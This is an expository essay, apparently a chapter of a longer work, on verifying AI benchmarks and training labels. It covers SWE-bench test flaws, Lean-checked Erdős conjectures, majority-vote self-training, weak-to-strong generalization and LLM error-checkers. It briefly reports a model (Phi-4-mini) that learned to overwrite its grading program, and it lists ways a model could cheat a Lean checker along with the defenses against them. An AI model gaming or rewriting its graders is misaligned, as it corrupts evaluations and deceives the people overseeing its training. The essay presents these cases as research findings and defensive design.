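Tests can accept a wrong program when the people who wrote them overlooked a kind of input. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and a program starts with zero and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The program passes every test with positive numbers, but for the list −3, −1 it returns 0 instead of −1. Tests can also be too strict, for instance if they require a particular error message that the task never mentioned.

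Both faults are common in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a bug in real open-source software. The tests come from the programmers who wrote the original fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, partly because some of the tasks had been in leading models' training data.

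The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models had failed, and tasks with unfair tests are likely to be among those. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500. The 362 tasks that OpenAI did not choose could have the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong repairs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker searched for repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled.

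SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same type, and OpenAI estimated in 2026 that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. OpenAI has an interest in such findings, since faulty tests lower its models' scores. But some faults are likely, because developers wrote the tests to protect a particular piece of software, not to judge every possible repair.

Models can also write tests, but they are not yet a good substitute. In the study with the automated attacker, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to fix the weak ones wrongly rejected the original, correct repair. Running each new test on the known repair catches this fault, and a procedure that included this check fixed 9 of 11 weak tasks for $3.60. The check works only if someone has already written a correct repair.

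Weak tests don't always spoil training. In one experiment, loose tests on short programming tasks raised the model's rewards by about 8 points without affecting its accuracy on other problems, because the model did not learn to exploit them. Training goes much worse when a model can change the tests. One small model, Phi-4-mini, learned to overwrite the program that graded it. It did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

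### What Lean can and cannot check

Mathematics allows a stricter check. Lean, a proof assistant, is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It would have rejected the First Proof solutions that relied on "standard arguments" or on a theorem that didn't exist.

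A formal proof needs neither a reference answer nor a referee to check its steps. The person who writes a statement for a model to prove or disprove does not have to know whether it is true. For example, a model given the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime could disprove it with n = 40.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the claim that (n − 5) + 5 = n for every natural number n is obvious on paper but false in Lean, where subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 3. A model could correctly disprove the statement without showing anything about the mathematics. A statement can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other. If they require n to be both above 5 and below 3, for example, any conclusion follows.

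Such errors occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were empty and too easy, and others were impossible to prove. To find such errors, a person has to understand both the mathematics and Lean's conventions.

Sometimes even the original question is unclear. One problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns the density of a set of numbers, and density has several definitions. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. Lean can confirm both results, but only a mathematician can judge which one answers Erdős's question.

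### Sixty-eight open problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, uses Lean to test models on problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. From the 652 still open, he chose those he thought most interesting and difficult, which became the benchmark's 68 formal conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one. The benchmark has no answer key, so it can't contain wrong reference answers like those Epoch had to correct in the original FrontierMath.

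Volunteers and others had already written 50 of the statements for a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes these statements as fairly simple but warns that they may contain errors, because Epoch's staff are not Lean experts. Epoch was looking for more specialists to review them.

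The checking program also has to guard against cheating. A model could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, add the conjecture as an axiom, or switch off part of Lean's own checking. The program compares the submitted statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel on a separate system.

Five models each attempted all 68 conjectures once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, one for $218 and the other for $247, and the other four models resolved none. If each attempt cost the full $300, GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts would come to roughly $10,000 per resolved conjecture.

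Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Astra resolved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One result disproved a 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, and Lean's check needed no expert time. If each attempt had instead produced a written proof, and refereeing had cost as much as in First Proof's second batch, experts would have charged about $318,000 to reject them all.

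Specialists still had work to do before and after the proofs were checked. Bloom had to judge which problems mattered and which formal version best captured each one. After the proofs passed, he had to work out their arguments. He and Adamczewski write that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the proofs, and Bloom found one argument easier to understand after recasting it in terms of lattices. A laboratory can skip working out the arguments if it only wants a reward for training, but mathematicians need to understand them to use the ideas.

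Writing a proof in Lean can also be far harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The paper could cite a deep theorem in one sentence, but Lean's library did not contain it, so the Lean version had to prove it from scratch. A model with a correct argument could easily use up its $300 budget before finishing a formal proof like this, so a failure in FrontierMath Erdős does not show that the model lacked the mathematical idea.

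These costs should fall as the library grows, and models already write much of the code. Outside mathematics, a more basic obstacle is that Lean can't check whether assumptions about the world are true. It can verify the algebra in the question about orbiting masses once a physicist has supplied the force equation, but it can't determine whether the third mass is light enough to ignore. It can't check a claim about what a drug does to a cell until someone has turned the biology into axioms, and most of the doubt would then be about the axioms.

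### Screening answers that nobody knows

*UQ* (2025) extends the use of unsolved questions beyond formal mathematics. Its questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, many of them on technical subjects. Rules, then language models, then human reviewers filtered out unsuitable questions.

*UQ* has no reference answers to compare with, so it relies on validators, which are language models instructed to look for reasons to accept or reject an answer. A model that can't answer a question may still detect that a proposed answer contradicts itself or doesn't address the question. People then examine the answers that pass.

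Human checkers confirmed some of the answers that passed the validators and found others to be wrong, and *UQ* gives examples of both. A pass is therefore a reason to have an expert read the answer, but it isn't reliable enough to use as a label.

How much reading this saves depends on how many wrong answers the validators catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a different model, judging answers without a reference, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes looked more plausible.

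Suppose a weak model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them right, and the validator accepts 80% of the right ones. At the first rejection rate, experts would read 344 answers to find 40 right ones. If a stronger model got 200 of 1,000 right, experts would read 824 answers at the second rate to find 160 right ones. Screening would reduce the reading by about two-thirds with the weak model and by less than a fifth with the strong one.

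## Training and auditing with fewer expert labels

People still have to write the answer keys, tests and formal statements that answer-checking programs use. The remaining candidates in the sixth premise are meant to reduce the need for expert labels or make them cheaper. A laboratory can buy labels on easier questions and hope that the training carries over to harder ones, or use a model's most common answer as the reference answer. It can also have a model search an answer key for mistakes, so that specialists read only the suspicious items.

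### Easy examples and hard tests

Hase and colleagues tested the first idea on four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They divided each set into easy and hard questions by human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They then gave Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, either easy or hard examples with answers, and tested it on hard questions. In the simplest version, they only put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others, they trained a small classifier or a set of extra weights on 160 examples.

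Let U be the model's score on hard questions without any examples, E its score with easy examples and H its score with hard ones. The share of the possible gain that easy labels recover is

(E − U) / (H − U).

If a model scores 50% without examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gain from hard ones. Hase and colleagues usually found a share between 70% and 100%. A high share can still mean a small benefit, because if hard examples add only two points, easy examples that recover the whole gain also add only two.

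The share of the gain recovered fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college-level questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge from pretraining, and Ye and colleagues argue the same about small sets of reasoning traces. If so, easy labels would also fail where that knowledge is missing. The experiments also needed hard questions with reliable answers to measure success, and Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

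### What the same money buys

Suppose a laboratory has $720,000 to spend on labels. It can buy 100 research-level questions at the hypothetical price of $7,200 each, or 2,400 graduate-level questions at $300 each, a little more than GPQA's cost per question after accounting for disagreements. Suppose also that 4% of the graduate-level questions and 20% of the research-level questions have wrong answers. The 20% figure is about the error rate that remained in the earlier example after review by two validators who shared the writers' misconceptions.

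| | Research-level | Graduate-level |
|---|---|---|
| Price per question | $7,200 | $300 |
| Questions | 100 | 2,400 |
| Right answers | 80 | 2,304 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 96 |

If each wrong label cancels the effect of a right one, the hard set has the same effect as 60 correct labels and the easy set the same effect as 2,208. A hard label would have to teach the model 37 times as much as an easy one for the hard set to be the better purchase.

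This comparison is too generous to the easy set, because additional labels can soon stop helping. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning on as few as eight questions. With eight mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its reward levelled off, and a version trained on 2,048 questions had gained no more by that point. Llama-3.2-3B gained only 10.8 points from eight questions and needed at least 512 to generalise well. It quickly learned to answer its training questions correctly, but its reasoning did not support its answers.

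Part of Qwen's gain may come from learning the expected format, as in the experiments with random rewards. The experiment also used more than eight labels. Rahman and colleagues first discarded every question that the model always or never solved in 16 attempts, which required reference answers for the whole pool.

If both sets are large enough, the choice depends on their error rates and on how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Let G be the gain from clean hard labels. If 20% of the hard labels are wrong and each wrong label cancels a correct one, the gain falls to (1 − 2 × 0.20)G, or 0.60G. Easy labels with a 4% error rate that recover a share s of the gain produce (1 − 2 × 0.04)sG, or 0.92sG. The easy set is therefore better when s is above about 65%. By this rule, the eighth-grade examples in the experiment by Hase and colleagues would be better than college-level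 examples with 20% errors, and the third-grade examples would be worse.

Hase and colleagues tested milder versions of this comparison. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy labels more often than not produced a better score on hard questions. When hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, easy labels were the better choice once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones. At the frontier, the price difference would be much larger, but the model would also have to generalize across a larger gap in difficulty.

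### Learned graders and weak teachers

Labels on easy questions can also train a grader that scores attempts at hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on the MATH competition problems in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained a model on solutions to problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3, and trained the grader, a process reward model, on labels for individual solution steps at the same levels. The model then attempted problems at all five levels. Rewards on the easy problems were based on both the grader's scores and whether the final answer was correct, while rewards on the hard problems were based only on the grader's scores.

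Accuracy on the easy levels rose from 28.2% to 45.4%, but on levels 4 and 5 it rose only from 12.2% to 14.9%. In a second version, with different solutions and automatically generated step labels, accuracy on the hard levels rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems. The model's overall score of 34.0% was still slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels.

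The grader was more useful for choosing among finished attempts. A larger model scored 52.5% on the whole test when the grader weighted the votes of 1,024 attempts, compared with 43% to 46% for an unweighted vote among 256. Sun and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to write solutions. Many former contestants could solve the hard problems in their study, and the answers were already known.

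Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human expert with a small model. They trained a model at the level of GPT-2 on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the small model's score and the score GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers. When the researchers also trained GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer.

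This measure starts from the weak teacher's score, whereas the one Hase and colleagues use starts from the strong model's own score without labels. The difference matters because a strong model can often beat a weak teacher before any training. For example, the teacher might score 60%, while the strong model scores 75% untrained and 90% after training on true answers. If the strong model then learns nothing from the teacher, the first measure still counts it as having recovered half of the gap.

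The method also depends on the strong model's knowledge. In an experiment in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers. *SwS* (2025) had more success with a reasoning model that was generally better than its teacher. *SwS* dropped problems on which teacher and student consistently disagreed, and the student improved after training on the rest. This filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes, but it also removes problems that the teacher got right and the student always got wrong, where an expert's label would add most.

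Burns and colleagues knew the true answers and withheld them. They point out that GPT-4's training text already contained human answers to similar tasks, which may have made correct answers unusually easy to draw out of it. No one has written down the answer to an unsolved question, so a model would have to work it out.

### Where the transfer stops

Later experiments have been less encouraging about training on easy questions. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on how thousands of models had performed on them. They divided each dataset into ten difficulty groups, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than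 it had without training.

Their ranking had little to do with human measures of difficulty such as grade level. This complicates the budget example, because a laboratory pays for specialist hours, which depend on how hard a question is for humans, while transfer may depend on how hard it is for the model. The price of labeling a question is therefore a poor guide to how well training on it will transfer.

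Reinforcement learning has limits similar to those Kordi and colleagues found when they trained models to imitate answers. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on simpler mathematics problems improved at first on more complex ones, but the gains then levelled off. On one task, a model trained on the first four levels of complexity solved 3% of problems at the fifth, the same share as before training.

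Training on questions that are too easy can also narrow what a model can solve. *QuestA* (2025) compared reinforcement learning on about 4,000 easy problems and on about 4,000 hard ones. The easy problems made the model more confident in its usual methods but less likely to find a solution in several attempts. The hard problems avoided this, but the model learned from them very slowly. A laboratory would therefore still want some labelled questions near its target level, even if most of its set is easy.

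### Using the majority answer as the key

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, trains a model without an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, took the most common answer as the reference, and rewarded attempts that matched it. They trained on 32 of the attempts and repeated the process with the updated model.

The models were trained on the test questions without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where it did almost as well as a model trained on the true answers. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Five other models gained between 1 and 5 points on GPQA Diamond, far less than they gained on most of the mathematics tests.

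Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among 64 attempts will pick the right answer about 95% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote will pick it only about 5% of the time. Voting therefore makes labels much more accurate on questions the model usually gets right, and much less accurate on questions where it usually gives the same wrong answer.

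Either outcome is possible for the question about two orbiting masses. The table shows 16 attempts in two invented cases. The weight is how strongly GRPO, the training algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforces or discourages each attempt.

| Answer | Attempts, case 1 | Weight, case 1 | Attempts, case 2 | Weight, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −R(1 + 5α/12), the right answer | 9 | +0.88 | 5 | −1.00 |
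| −R(1 − 7α/12), measured from M₁ | 4 | −1.13 | 8 | +1.00 |
| Various other wrong answers | 3 | −1.13 | 3 | −1.00 |

In the first case, training makes the right answer more common and the next vote more reliable. In the second, the five correct attempts get the same penalty as the three confused ones. The answer measured from M₁ becomes more common, wins the next vote by a larger margin, and is reinforced again. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop and tries to break it by checking answers with an outside tool, which again requires something a program can check.

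### Wrong votes that do little harm

Zuo and colleagues found that the method could work even when most of the votes were wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all attempts. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong attempts didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward.

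The 92% doesn't guarantee that training reinforces correct answers. If 2 of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 1 is right and the other 13 all give different wrong answers, 13 of the 16 rewards are correct. But training reinforces only the two wrong attempts that agree, each with a weight of +2.65 because rewarded attempts are rare. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds positive rewards unless one answer has a clear lead. This avoids reinforcing weak majorities, but a wrong answer with a clear lead would still be rewarded.

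*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a better explanation of why errors in majority-vote labels often do so little damage. All the questions in a batch change the same model, so at normal batch sizes a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong labels on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out. Measurements on five models suggest that the majority-vote errors were as unrelated as random ones. Models trained on the true answers still performed better.

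By this account, a few percent of labels that repeat the same misconception could do more harm than a much larger share of unrelated mistakes. This would also apply to expert answer keys that repeat the same textbook error.

### When training on votes collapses

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers can eliminate the little accuracy it has on questions that are too hard for it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model trained this way on the 2025 AIME, where its majority answers were almost always wrong. Its attempts converged until nearly all of them gave the same answer to each problem, and accuracy fell to zero. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, which may leave too few unrelated errors to cancel out.

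Average scores can hide a model getting worse on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked three models' performance on each problem in two benchmarks during training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems, and mostly became more consistent on these. They learned to solve only another 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%.

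The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average score on the benchmark still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of the declines were probably small.

Lin and colleagues also found an early warning that requires no answer key. The right answer appeared in 41.1% of Llama's attempts on MATH-500 while the majority answers were still changing from one round to the next, but in 3.3% once the majorities settled. They reduced or skipped updates on problems where the model seemed to be settling on a wrong answer, and gave some reward to answers that came close to winning the vote. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 2025 AIME from 15.6% to 24.1%, a gain of two or three problems.

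A few well-placed expert labels may also prevent a collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), supplying the true answers to selected questions whose majority answer was wrong substantially reduced collapse. But the most successful selection method used the true answers, which a laboratory would not have. The laboratory would have to guess which majority answers were wrong, which is difficult because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a right one.

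All these experiments used benchmarks whose answers the researchers knew and withheld from the model. Without those answers, the run that ended at zero would have looked like a success, because the model's attempts matched the reference more often in every round. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a rising internal reward can hide several such failures, and argues for evidence independent of the training. For hard reasoning questions, that evidence usually comes from a smaller set of questions whose answers experts have established.

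### Flags for a specialist to settle

A model can also save expert time in auditing by reading every item and flagging those that look wrong. A specialist then decides whether each flag is justified. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath worked roughly this way. The specialist reviews only a small part of the set and starts from a specific objection.

Published papers are a good test of this method because reviewers have already read them and nobody has a list of their remaining mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and invalid steps in proofs, and a second reviewed each finding to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

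The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. One confirmed mistake was in a proof that two graphs with the same numerical summary must share the same set of end nodes, but the summary showed only that the pooled values were the same. The researchers may have been too willing to agree with their own checker, since they read its reasoning before they decided.

Bianchi and colleagues tested how much the checker missed by putting 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them on average, and 67% of those in mathematics. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot than ones that authors and reviewers have overlooked, so the checker could miss more than 40% of real mistakes.

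The checker was also only a rough guide to which mistakes were serious. Human reviewers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, and the checker had marked 62 of them that way. A specialist who read only the flags with that mark would have missed the other 24.

Suppose a checker with the same rates audited 1,000 questions, of which 200 had wrong reference answers. It would flag 120 of the wrong answers and 24 of the right ones. If a specialist needed eight hours per question at $150 an hour, checking the flagged answers would cost about $173,000, compared with $1.2 million for the full set. The share of wrong answers would fall from 20% to 8%.

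With a cleaner answer key, more of the same checker's flags would be false alarms. It flagged 3% of the right answers in this example, so if only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag 12 of them along with about 29 right ones. The specialist would then spend most of the work on right answers. The rates may also be lower for answer keys than for papers, because a paper contains a derivation to examine and a benchmark item may contain only an answer.

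These figures describe the checker, not its effect on the people who use it. To measure that effect, organisers would have to give similar specialists the same items with and without the flags, and compare the errors they found, the false alarms they accepted and the time they took. Bianchi and colleagues did not do this. A specialist with a list of flags might work much faster, but might also accept a persuasive objection too easily or stop looking for mistakes elsewhere.

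### Mistakes that the checker shares

A checker finds a wrong answer only if it has some reason to flag it. If the writer of the orbiting-masses question mistakenly measured from M₁ and the checker does the same, the checker will also get −R(1 − 7α/12) and won't flag the error. A second copy of the same model will probably give the same answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, a second checker whose misses were unrelated to the first's would find 48 of the 80 remaining errors, while one that missed the same errors would find none.

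Flagging only the questions that models fail saves money by skipping those that every model answers "correctly", but it has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a model filter, models might have given the recorded wrong answer on 10 of the 50 faulty questions. An audit of the questions they failed would find at most the other 40. The 10 it missed would mostly reflect common misconceptions, which specialists are also most likely to share.

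To estimate how many wrong answers went unflagged, specialists can solve a random sample of the unflagged questions without seeing the recorded answers or the models' attempts. In the example, 80 of the 856 unflagged questions have wrong answers, so a sample of 100 should include about 9 of them. At eight hours per question, the sample would cost $120,000, which adds about 70% to the cost of checking the flags. Without it, the organisers would not know that 8% of the answers were still wrong.

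Better models should find more errors, but the errors may also get harder to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models became better critics while their own answers became harder to criticise. It also cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight, including debate between models, which found that all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

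The sixth premise therefore holds at the frontier, but it overstates how many expert labels a laboratory needs elsewhere. Easy labels and majority votes can replace most expert labels where a model already has the knowledge and usually reasons correctly. The experiments that support this used questions with known answers, so they do not show that the methods work where no available expert can supply an answer. The audit of published papers did find mistakes that nobody had listed, but people still had to recognise each mistake once the checker had pointed to it.
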